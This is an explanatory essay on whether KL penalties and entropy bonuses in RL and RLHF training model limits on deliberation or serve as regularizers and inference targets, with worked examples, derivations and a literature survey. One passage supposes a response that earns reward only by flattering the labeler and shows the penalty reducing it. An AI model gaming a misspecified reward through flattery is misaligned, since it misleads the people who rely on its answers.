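# Whether KL penalties and entropy regularization in AI training model real computational limits

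## The KL and entropy terms and the question about them

Reinforcement learning trains a system's policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output (a chess move, a motor command, a paragraph of text) a probability in any given situation. A person, a program or another model assigns each output a number, the reward, and training shifts probability towards the outputs that earn higher rewards. Many training methods also subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference distribution, or add a bonus for keeping the policy random. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the bonus an entropy, two quantities from information theory.

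Economists and cognitive scientists use the same formula to model an agent with a limited capacity for thought. The agent balances the value of its choice against the effort of reaching it, and the KL divergence represents that effort. This raises the question of whether the corresponding term in an AI system's training objective also represents the effort of thinking or only has the same mathematical form.

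### Reference, divergence and entropy

Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict text and then, usually, to imitate good answers. The resulting model gives some probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and those probabilities are the usual reference distribution, written π_ref. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint of the reinforcement learning run instead.

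The KL divergence measures how far a new policy π has moved from the reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which the new policy has raised or lowered each output's probability, with the average taken over the outputs the new policy produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions can change its value, so it isn't strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one.

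Because the KL divergence in this direction averages over the new policy's outputs, the penalty falls heavily on outputs that the reference rarely produced. If the new policy always gives a reply to which the reference assigned a one-in-a-million probability, the divergence is 13.8 nats. If the reference assigned the reply zero probability, the divergence is infinite, and no amount of reward can offset it.

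The KL divergence can't be computed exactly for a language model because that would require summing over all possible replies. In the usual implementation, as Lambert describes it, the model being trained generates a reply, both it and the reference model compute the log-probability of that reply token by token, and the difference between the totals is used to estimate the divergence.

Entropy, unlike KL divergence, is calculated without a reference policy. It is H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y), which is zero when the policy always gives the same output and reaches its maximum, log n, when the policy gives each of n outputs equal probability.

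### The objective and its exact optimum

Put together, the objective is the expected reward minus the price of the divergence:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

E_π[r] is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the second term, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best output, or on several if they tie. The paper calls this distribution collapse. Better exploration or a more accurate reward does not fix it, since even a perfect reward would lead a language model to produce a single output. Collapse also appears in practice as lost fluency and diversity, and the paper lists cases from translation, summarization, story generation and code.

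With the penalty, the optimum has a closed form. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescaling so that everything sums to one:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the reward-tilted reference. To see that it is the best policy, take logarithms of the second line and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β[log π\*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. Substitute that into J. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

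J(π) = β[log Z − KL(π‖π\*)]

The first term inside the brackets does not depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum, its score is β · log Z, and any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π\*. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore equivalent to matching the target distribution π\*, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian posterior.

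The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A neural network can match a given distribution only as closely as its parameters and training allow, and the proof does not guarantee a close match.

The optimal policy π\* multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that depends on the output only through its reward. Two replies with equal reward therefore keep the relative odds they had in the reference. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on π\* as halving β.

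Much of the bounded-rationality literature writes β for the inverse temperature, the reciprocal of the coefficient above, so a large β there means a weak penalty. In this report, β is always the penalty per nat, so a value of 2 in the other convention becomes 0.5.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a question, A, B and C. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. So the model usually gives the worst response and rarely gives the best one.

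At β = 1 the exponentials multiply the reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, producing 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. These sum to Z = 1.75, and dividing by Z gives an optimum of about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the optimum moves to about 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
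| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

At β = 1, a policy that always gives the best answer, C, scores worse than the unchanged reference policy. The optimal policy still gives the worthless answer A 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. Each additional nat of divergence also raises expected reward by less. The first quarter of a nat adds 0.46, the next 0.85 nats add 0.57, and the last 1.9 nats, needed to reach certainty, add only 0.62. The optimal policy approaches "always C" as β falls towards zero and returns to the reference as β grows.

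### The entropy bonus as a special case

Now let the reference be uniform, so that each of n outputs has probability 1/n. The divergence becomes KL(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π), and the objective becomes

E_π[r] + β · H(π) − β · log n

The last term is a constant, so it does not change which policy is best. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as penalizing divergence from a policy that picks uniformly at random. In the example, an entropy bonus with β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The best answer, C, gets two thirds of the probability, compared with a fifth under the KL penalty with the same β. The difference comes entirely from the old policy's tendency to answer A.

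Conversely, a KL penalty against any reference is equivalent to an entropy bonus with β · log π_ref(y) added to each output's reward. With β = 1, the adjusted rewards of A, B and C are −0.36, −0.39 and −1.00, which is why A ends up narrowly ahead of B, with C well behind.

### Where the terms occur

The KL term is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned text predictors into assistants. People compare outputs, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and then they train the language model to score well on the reward model. Lambert describes a KL penalty on generated samples as the regularizer in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. He reports that when optimization moves models too far from the reference model, they repeat themselves, switch languages, or write plausible mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers.

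Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used an early version of the KL penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles, subtracting β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sample. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it keeps the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style. None of these reasons concerns the computation needed to run the model. This is some evidence that the designers did not intend the penalty to model computational limits, though it could still do so.

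Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the optimum's tilted form follows from the objective itself, whether developers pursue it with PPO, GRPO or DPO, three common procedures for updating a language model.

In robotics and game playing there is often no pretrained policy worth preserving, so the reference is uniform instead. Soft Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action, including future entropy, and then picks actions with probability proportional to exp(value/β). Soft actor-critic has the same goal but trains a separate network to produce such actions directly. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) mentions different motives here, which are to encourage exploration and to discourage overly deterministic policies that lead to biased estimates of reward. Control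 as inference, a framework that unites many of these methods, derives the same expressions from the probability of each action given that the agent succeeds.

Gottwald and Braun also find the formula in game theory, in economic models of limited attention, and in the theory of decisions that must still work when the decision-maker's model has errors. Because it has so many uses, the formula alone is not enough to determine what its terms mean in any one of them.

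### Bounded rationality

Traditional economics imagines an agent who knows the options, ranks the outcomes and calculates the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this agent with one whose rationality fits "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". This idea was named "bounded rationality" two years later. Simon argued that a limit on calculation can constrain a choice in the same way as a limit on how fast an animal can run. His agents therefore simplify the problem. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it, without working out the best price attainable. In chess, Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He analysed two such positions by looking only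 for moves that led to clearly won positions, and examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, many economists turned Simon's idea into optimization under constraints, while Simon himself wanted to know the actual procedure, including how the search runs and when it stops. In the economists' version, the agent behaves as if it had weighed the quality of a decision against the resources needed to reach it, whatever goes on inside it.

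The theory with the KL term takes the first form. It scores a decision by expected utility minus a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the choice probabilities after deliberation from those before it. This gives J, with utility in place of reward. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) uses the penalty to represent limits of time, energy, memory and computational effort, and treats the inverse temperature (1/β) as the agent's "degree of rationality".

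### What is at stake between the readings

Two agents could both give A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. One starts with the reference habits, considers a few candidate answers and settles on one that seems good enough, because it has no time to consider more. The other is a network that learned these probabilities in training. It produces any of the three answers with the same amount of arithmetic, and it would need no extra time to answer C every time. Both agents get the same score on J because they behave identically. As Gottwald and Braun concede about every cost function of this kind, the divergence depends only on the starting and final probabilities, not on how the agent got from one to the other.

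If the KL term does measure a computational limit, then β reflects the agent's resources, and 40% of its answers are worthless because those resources are limited. With more time or faster hardware, the agent should move down the table towards C, and with less time it should fall back to A. Its mistakes should cluster where the stakes are small, because the extra reward there doesn't justify the extra computation. Anyone who knew the reference and β could predict much of how such systems behave, including ones that haven't been built yet.

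If the term is a regularizer, or a way of specifying a target for inference, the developers choose β according to how far they trust the reward over the reference and how much variety they want to keep. The 40% is then the target of training, not a way of saving computation. More computation at run time would leave the probabilities roughly unchanged, and better training would bring the model closer to 0.40. Randomness in the outputs would not be evidence of how much computation the system uses or how much it could do.

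Under the remaining reading, the term deliberately limits optimization pressure to guard against a wrong reward. Suppose C earns its reward of 2 only because it flatters the labeler. Unpenalized training would produce a policy that always gives the flattering answer, while the policy trained at β = 1 gives it about one time in five and the one at β = 0.5 gives it about half the time. That reduction is useful, but it comes from how the developers trained the agent, which may be perfectly able to find C. Better hardware would not remove this restraint, though further training with a smaller penalty might. An agent held back by scarce computation, by contrast, would lose its restraint as computation became more plentiful.

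These readings can overlap. Developers might add the penalty to keep text coherent, and divergence might still rise with computation in some systems. Testing this requires comparing a policy's divergence with the computation it uses and checking that trained models end up near π\*.

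## The view that KL divergence measures the cost of deliberation

The argument that the KL term measures the cost of thinking goes back to Ortega and Braun (2010), who proposed a formal link between a decision-maker's limits and information theory. They developed the argument over the next five years, most fully in the 2015 paper *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, written with Justin Dyer, Kee-Eung Kim and Naftali Tishby.

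In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) argue against the perfectly rational agent of traditional economics, which can work out the best action without using any resources. They give the example of an antelope fleeing a predator, which would probably be eaten before it finished comparing every escape route.

### Interrupted deliberation

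Ortega and colleagues reject meta-reasoning, in which the agent maximizes utility minus a penalty for thinking, because it gives the agent a harder problem than the original. The agent must now find both a good option and the right amount of effort to spend finding it. Solving this harder problem also takes effort, which the agent should account for too, and so on without end. For example, a chess player can spend time deciding how long to think about a move, but deciding how long to spend on *that* decision also uses up the clock.

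Their alternative is an agent that never reasons about its limits. It searches for the best option until something interrupts it, then acts on whatever it has found. An observer who doesn't know how far the search got can only assign a probability to each choice. The randomness in the policy therefore reflects the observer's ignorance, and the agent could be deterministic. The agent also never calculates the penalized objective J, which the theorist uses to describe where an interrupted search tends to end up.

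The 2012 paper describes a simple version of such a search. An agent draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and keeps track of the largest number so far. More draws give a better result, but each draw adds less than the one before. In the paper's example, the balls are numbered 1 to 10, with high numbers rare, and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the result. The expected result after these deductions peaks at around 35 draws.

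### The price of narrowing a choice

To put a general price on search, Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that has a set B of options and wants one from a smaller set A inside it. The agent draws options from B at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities, until one falls in A. If N is the number of draws, then on average

E[N] = 1 / Pr(A|B)

In the three-response example, the reference gives the best response, C, a probability of 0.05, so sampling from it until C appears takes 20 draws on average.

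The cost ought to rise with the length of the search, but that alone doesn't say how fast. Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper settles the question with three requirements:

- The cost depends only on the probability Pr(A|B), and not on what the options happen to be.
- Reaching a less probable set costs more.
- Narrowing the options in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing them all at once.

The third requirement does most of the work. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely options and narrows them to four, then to two, then to one. Each stage has probability 1/2, and the whole process has probability 1/8. So reaching a set with probability 1/8 must cost exactly three times as much as reaching one with probability 1/2. In general the probabilities of successive stages multiply while their costs add, and the only functions that do this and also satisfy the second requirement are multiples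 of the logarithm:

cost(A|B) = −β · log Pr(A|B) = β · log E[N]

The constant β converts nats into units of utility.

There is also a physical argument for the logarithm. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) considers a gas particle in a box at constant temperature T. Confining the particle to a fraction p of the volume gives −ln p nats of information about its position and takes kT · ln(1/p) of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The 2012 paper extends this to a coin, a door and a train, each of which can represent one bit. Turning a train around takes far more work than flipping a coin, so the work per nat depends on the device.

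The piston argument gives good reason to think that changing a distribution takes energy, but much weaker grounds for estimating how much energy any particular machine uses. At room temperature the ideal minimum is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat, so moving the example's policy from the reference to "always C", a divergence of three nats, would take about 10⁻²⁰ joules. Practical computers all use far more than that, and the piston argument doesn't show that their actual consumption is proportional to the ideal.

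The additivity requirement also assumes that the method of search doesn't matter. Suppose a hundred equally likely options are arranged in ten groups of ten. Drawing from all of them until the right one comes up takes 100 draws on average. Drawing groups until the right group comes up, and then members of that group, takes 10 + 10 = 20. The logarithmic cost is the same in both cases, because log 100 = log 10 + log 10. A defender would reply that this is intended, since the cost measures how far the agent has narrowed its choice. But then the cost no longer counts draws, which is what made it look like a measure of effort. In the urn example, each draw cost the agent 0.02, so the total grew linearly with the number of draws, not logarithmically.

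### From the price to the penalized objective

Deliberation usually changes the probabilities of many options at once, without settling on a single set. The measure above extends to this case. Before deliberation, the search needed to reach option y by random draws is −β · log π_ref(y). Afterwards it is −β · log π(y). The difference, β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], is the amount of search deliberation has saved. Averaging it over the options the agent then chooses gives β · KL(π‖π_ref), and subtracting this from expected utility gives J. Ortega and Braun call J a free energy difference, after the quantity in physics that combines a system's energy with its entropy.

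The 2012 derivation goes the other way, from behavior to objective. Each option starts with a "cost potential", which is higher the less likely the agent was to choose that option. A gain in utility lowers an option's potential and so makes the option more probable. The new probabilities are exactly those of the reward-tilted reference, the distribution that maximizes J. The trade-off between utility and divergence therefore follows from the axioms and isn't a separate assumption.

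In the theory, the maximum of J, β · log Z, is the certainty equivalent of the decision, which is the sure payoff the agent would accept in place of making the choice. In the three-response example, it lies between 0.35, the average reward of the reference, and 2, the reward of C, and it rises as the penalty shrinks. So two agents facing the same options can value the decision differently because one is better at deciding.

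### The rejection sampler

Ortega and colleagues also give a procedure whose output follows the reward-tilted reference exactly, without computing Z or listing the options. It is a form of rejection sampling:

1. Draw a candidate y from the reference.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward available.
3. If it fails, throw it away and draw again.

The sampler always accepts a candidate with the highest reward, and accepts others less often the further they fall short. The chance of drawing y and then accepting it is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the tilted reference before rescaling. Adding up these chances over all outputs gives the probability that a single draw succeeds, and its reciprocal is the average number of draws:

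E[N] = exp(r_max/β) / Z

In the example with β = 1, the sampler accepts A about 14% of the time, B about 37% of the time and C always, so it needs 7.39/1.75 ≈ 4.2 draws on average. With β = 0.5 it needs about 10.3, so a smaller penalty does mean more search, as the theory predicts.

The KL divergence alone doesn't give these numbers, however. If the number of draws were the exponential of the divergence, the sampler would need only 1.3 and 3.0 draws. The missing part comes from taking the logarithm of E[N] and comparing it with the divergence of the tilted reference, which is E[r]/β − log Z. The log Z terms match, which leaves

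log E[N] = KL + E[(r_max − r)/β]

where the averages are over the sampler's outputs. The second term is the average shortfall from the best reward, divided by β. It is never negative, so the KL divergence is one part of the log search effort and the whole of it only in special cases.

| β | Expected draws | Log of expected draws | KL (nats) | Shortfall term | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.44 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.3 |
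| 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.34 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 18.2 | 2.90 | 2.54 | 0.37 | 12.6 |
| approaching 0 | 20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 20 |

At β = 1, the shortfall term makes up most of the log effort. The two measures agree only when the policy becomes certain to answer C, the case described by the formula E[N] = 1/Pr(A|B).

The gap arises because the number of draws depends on the largest density ratio, where an output's density ratio is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's outputs. At β = 1 the sampler raises the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.21, a factor of 4.2, which is exactly the number of draws it needs on average. No procedure that draws from the reference and returns one of its draws could produce the same policy with fewer draws on average, because C turns up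 in only one draw in twenty and a procedure can't return C more often than it draws it.

The gap can be very large. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, with a reward of 10 and a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 1, adding D raises the KL divergence of the optimum only from 0.25 to 0.35 nats, because D makes up just over 1% of the optimum's outputs. But the sampler now needs about 12,400 draws on average, because it has to reject nearly all draws of the other responses to give D its correct share.

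The sampler looks much better when good options are common. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which an agent chooses among one million policies. Perfect rationality would require evaluating all of them, while the bounded agent inspects only a small fraction and still chooses well. Suppose the policies' utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the agent has no prior preference among them. With β = 0.01, the sampler needs about 100 draws and returns a policy worth 0.99 on average. It would need the same 100 draws for a billion policies, since E[N] depends on the proportion of good policies and not on the total number of policies. Finding the best of the million takes a million evaluations and adds only 0.01. This is the theory's most attractive feature, and it captures something true about large decision problems, where an agent can often choose well without evaluating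 every option.

Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper also ties 1/β to a number of samples, proving that when 1/β is a whole number, the reward-tilted reference approaches the distribution of the best of 1/β random samples, with the difference shrinking exponentially as 1/β grows. This is weak support for treating 1/β as a computational budget, because the two distributions converge only as both come to always choose the best option. They can be far apart at finite values of 1/β. In the example, the best of ten samples is C about 40% of the time, while the tilted reference with 1/β = 10 gives C more than 99.9% of the time. The theorem also holds when the samples come from a different distribution than the reference, provided that both give every option some chance, which suggests that it is little evidence of the budget an agent actually uses.

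### Elementary computations

The derivation depends heavily on the additivity requirement. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) starts from the weaker assumption that making a decision reduces uncertainty and uses up some resource.

Gottwald and Braun define an elementary computation using an idea from the economics of inequality. A Pigou–Dalton transfer moves income from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their positions, which reduces inequality. Applied to probabilities, it moves weight from a more likely option to a less likely one and makes the outcome more uncertain. An elementary computation is the reverse, a small shift of probability that makes the distribution more unequal. When the agent has a prior, they compare the ratio of each option's current probability to its prior probability, so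 an elementary computation moves weight towards an option with a higher ratio. In the three-response example, deliberation would consist of many small shifts from A towards B and C.

In this framework, a cost function is any measure that increases with every elementary computation. The KL divergence qualifies, but so do the squared distance between the distributions and a family of other divergences. These cost functions can rank the same distributions differently. With a uniform prior, for example, elementary computations can't turn (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) into (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) or the reverse, and some cost functions assign a higher cost to the first distribution while others assign a higher cost to the second. The idea that thinking reduces uncertainty therefore doesn't single out the KL divergence.

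Gottwald and Braun prove that, for a large class of cost functions, splitting a decision into stages never raises the total cost and can lower it. The KL divergence is the only cost, up to a constant factor, that splitting never changes. They therefore suggest that it may represent the processing that no strategy can avoid. For example, finding one item among 1,000 by checking them in turn takes about 500 steps on average, whereas repeatedly halving a sorted list takes about 10. The KL divergence from a uniform prior to certainty is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits, which matches the number of steps in the halving search.

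The KL divergence is better described as a lower bound on computation than as equal to it. A lower bound fits the rejection sampler, whose log effort is the KL divergence plus a non-negative term. However, Gottwald and Braun leave open when a cost of this kind would always equal a multiple of the KL divergence plus a non-negative remainder, which a general lower bound would require. The 10 halving steps also leave out the work of sorting the list, which has to be done first.

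Another result from Gottwald and Braun gives the cost interpretation considerable support. For a fixed reward and prior, every admissible cost of the reward-tilted reference rises as β falls, including costs that disagree with the KL divergence about other policies. So if an agent's choices follow the tilted form, its policies at different values of β can be ordered by cost without settling which cost function is correct. The result doesn't establish that real agents follow the tilted form, and it doesn't apply to a machine like the trained network described earlier, which uses the same computation for every answer.

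The divergence an agent needs also depends on its prior. In a simulated task by Gottwald and Braun, an agent has to identify which of 20 stimuli it faces, some of which are more frequent than others. An agent whose prior matches the situations it tends to meet reaches the same expected utility with less divergence than an agent with a uniform prior. They show that the best single prior is the average of the policies the agent ends up using across situations. If divergence measures the effort of deliberation, an agent with good habits can therefore do equally well with less deliberation.

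### Application to language models

Ortega has since applied the theory to the kind of training described in the previous section, in an unfinished note on his website, *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2024). He treats whole strings generated by a language model as the options and suggests rejection sampling as the most straightforward way to sample from the reward-tilted reference. He proposes estimating r_max when it is unknown, as it normally would be for a language model. An estimate that is too low would distort the result, because the sampler would always accept strings with rewards above the estimate, without favoring the best of them.

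Ortega acknowledges the difficulty that response D raised above. If the penalty is very weak and high-reward strings are extremely rare, the sampler could run almost indefinitely. Ortega's remedy is to approach the target in small steps, fine-tuning the model on accepted samples along the way.

He lists two advantages of policies with this form. The developer can control how complex the search is, which is the computational reading, and the policy is robust, since staying near its reference leaves it less exposed to adversarial changes in the reward. The note's argument against too weak a penalty is that the policy would overfit to a reward function that may be wrong. That is a reason to keep the penalty even with unlimited computation. His latest extension of the theory, *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026), also concerns protection against error. It treats a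 learner's ability to generalize as a hedge against the distortion from seeing one particular training sample.

Computer scientists normally measure the resources an algorithm needs by its time and space complexity, which describe how its running time and memory use grow with the size of the problem. Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper left the connection between these measures and their information costs to future work. In 2015, Ortega and colleagues wrote that the relation was still unknown.

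## The view that the terms are regularizers or a form of inference

Control engineers arrived at the same KL penalty without a theory of deliberation. They wanted to control machines subject to random noise, and the penalty appealed to them partly because it makes the problem easier to solve.

### Steering against uncontrolled dynamics

Todorov (2009) starts from a system that moves even when nobody steers it. A boat drifting on a current, for example, has some probability of reaching each nearby position a moment later. These probabilities, p(x'|x), are the passive dynamics, and they act as the reference distribution. The controller replaces them with probabilities of its own, u(x'|x), and pays

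cost = q(x) + KL(u‖p)

where q(x) is how undesirable the current state is. In his course slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014), Todorov adds the condition that the controller can't move the system anywhere the passive dynamics could never take it.

Control theorists minimize cost instead of maximizing reward, but the algebra is the same. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. It equals q(x) plus the smallest achievable sum of KL(u‖p) and the average of v(x') under u. That sum is the objective J with its sign reversed, with β = 1 and −v as the reward, so its minimum is −log Σ p(x'|x) · exp(−v(x')). Writing z(x) for exp(−v(x)) gives

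z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x'|x) · z(x')

This equation is linear in z, and standard numerical software solves it directly. The equation for an ordinary control problem has a minimum over actions at every state, which makes it nonlinear and usually much harder to solve.

Suppose the boat reaches a fork where the current is equally likely to carry it left, into clear water, or right, where the rest of the trip will cost 3. Then z is 1 on the left and 0.05 on the right. The best controller goes left 95% of the time, at a total expected cost of 0.64. Going left every time would cost log 2, or 0.69, so eliminating the remaining 5% chance of going right isn't worth the extra steering.

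This looks just like the behavior of an agent that has stopped deliberating early, but the penalty here is on the effort of steering. *Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control* (2020) notes that when both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance, the KL term becomes a quadratic penalty on control effort. If a push shifts the average next position by m and the noise has standard deviation σ, the penalty is m²/(2σ²). Doubling the push quadruples the penalty, no matter how long the controller took to choose it.

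The penalty also reduces computation here instead of penalizing it. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, restate Todorov's problems as KL minimization, so they can find the best controls by calculating probabilities. This lets them use approximate inference on a block-stacking task and a cooperative game that are too complex to solve exactly.

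The same mathematics is also used in models of the brain. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) replaces the passive dynamics with a default policy and penalizes the agent for departing from it. The KL term can therefore represent fuel in one model and the effort of overriding a habit in another.

### Control as inference

*What is value* traces the old idea of treating decisions as inference to Cooper and Shachter, who replaced reward with an auxiliary random variable, so that maximizing reward became maximizing the probability of a desired observation. Most later work cites the account in Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine gives each time step a true-or-false optimality variable and defines the probability that it is true as exp(r/β). This requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the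 highest possible reward from every reward ensures this. He then assumes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions probably led to that.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the probabilities of optimality are exp(r − 2), or 0.14, 0.37 and 1 for A, B and C. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, as before. The probabilities of optimality are also the rejection sampler's acceptance probabilities, so "accepted" in one theory means the same as "optimal" in the other. Ortega and colleagues treat the rejected draws as the agent's search. Levine's account has no rejected draws, because conditioning on an event is a calculation that doesn't require sampling.

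For decisions with several steps, let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in situation s, including everything that follows, and let V(s) be the value of being in s. With an entropy bonus, V(s) is the highest value any policy can reach of

Σ π(a) · [Q(s,a) − β · log π(a)]

Apart from a constant, this is J with Q as the reward and a uniform reference, so its maximum is the counterpart of β · log Z:

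V(s) = β · log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

The policy that reaches this maximum is π\*(a) = exp((Q(s,a) − V)/β). Combining the formula for V with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + average of V(s') over the next situations

gives the soft Bellman backup, which works from the last step to the first. With a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, each exponential is multiplied by π_ref(a). As β approaches zero, V approaches the ordinary maximum of Q.

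Levine shows that when the world is random, Bayes' rule alone doesn't give the average in the second equation. Exact conditioning replaces it with β · log of the average of exp(V/β), which produces reckless agents. If a gamble leads to a situation worth 10 with probability 1% and to one worth −10 otherwise, its average value is −9.8, but under exact conditioning at β = 1 its value is about 5.4. This happens because learning that everything went well is evidence of good luck as well as good choices. Levine corrects this with a standard technique called variational inference, which here means fixing the world's probabilities and looking for the policy that comes closest to the exact answer under that restriction.

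The usual objective is therefore Bayes' rule plus a restriction that the theorist adds. The restriction has no effect when a language model writes a reply on its own, since each token it picks is just added to the text. It matters when the model queries a search engine or talks with a person.

Algorithm designers have still found the control-as-inference framework useful. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it underlies soft actor-critic, several other methods and some techniques for guiding language models while they generate text. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) treats the framework as a special case of active inference, a theory from neuroscience that represents an agent's preferences as prior beliefs about what it will observe.

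### What the soft maximum costs to compute

Soft Q-learning learns Q by repeating the soft backup. For three actions worth 0, 1 and 2, the ordinary maximum is 2, and the soft value is 2.41 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 0.5. All of these calculations use the same three action values, but the soft ones also need three exponentials and a logarithm, and raising β doesn't remove any of them. An agent with a large β therefore does as much arithmetic as one that almost always picks the best action, even though its behavior looks severely limited.

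With continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, the sum becomes an integral that no one can compute exactly. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, estimate it from sampled actions and train a second network that turns random noise into actions with roughly the right probabilities. This network runs very fast, and the amount of arithmetic it does doesn't depend on β. Finding an ordinary maximum over a continuous range is no easier, so methods that seek it also train a network to propose actions.

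A larger penalty does reduce computation in one way, but only for an agent that estimates V by sampling, which can then use fewer samples. Response D has a reward of 10 and a reference probability of one in a million, so an agent that draws a hundred responses from the reference will almost certainly miss it. At β = 1 this barely matters, because the true value is 0.57 and the estimate without D is 0.56. At β = 0.5 the true value is 3.10, and the estimate without D is only 0.83.

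### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues apply the inference reading to language models. The pretrained model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each reply, and the reward-tilted reference is the posterior. KL-penalized training is then variational inference, a search for the network weights whose output distribution is closest to that posterior.

The most useful part of their argument is the distinction between modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, and inference, which means producing samples from it. Suppose a dialogue system must never curse, and the pretrained model curses in 10% of its replies. The target keeps the relative odds of all the clean replies and gives replies with curses zero probability. Developers can reach it by filtering, which means discarding any reply with a curse and generating another, or by fine-tuning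 the model until it stops cursing.

The target's KL divergence from the reference is 0.105 nats whether filtering or fine-tuning is used to reach it. Filtering needs 1.11 drafts per reply on average, while a fully successful fine-tuned model needs one. On this reading, the KL term helps define the target, and the amount of computation depends on the method used to reach it. I think this is the best argument that the KL term in language-model training doesn't measure computation.

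Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method works more because of its target distribution than because of reward maximization. Reward maximization without the KL term makes models degenerate. Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-penalized training. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching.

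Khalifa and colleagues (2021) rewarded a model with 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible, although one mention was enough. The training process must have caused this collapse, because countless varied texts earn the full reward. The example is therefore a little weaker as evidence against pure reward maximization than it looks. The KL penalty still helps, because the best policy under it keeps the reference model's relative odds among texts with equal reward.

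A more basic weakness is that the developer invents the evidence. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the data and a model of how they arose determine how much support each hypothesis gains. Here the developer decides, by setting β, whether one extra point of reward makes a reply e times or e² times as likely to be "optimal". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on setting β, and in practice developers choose it by other means.

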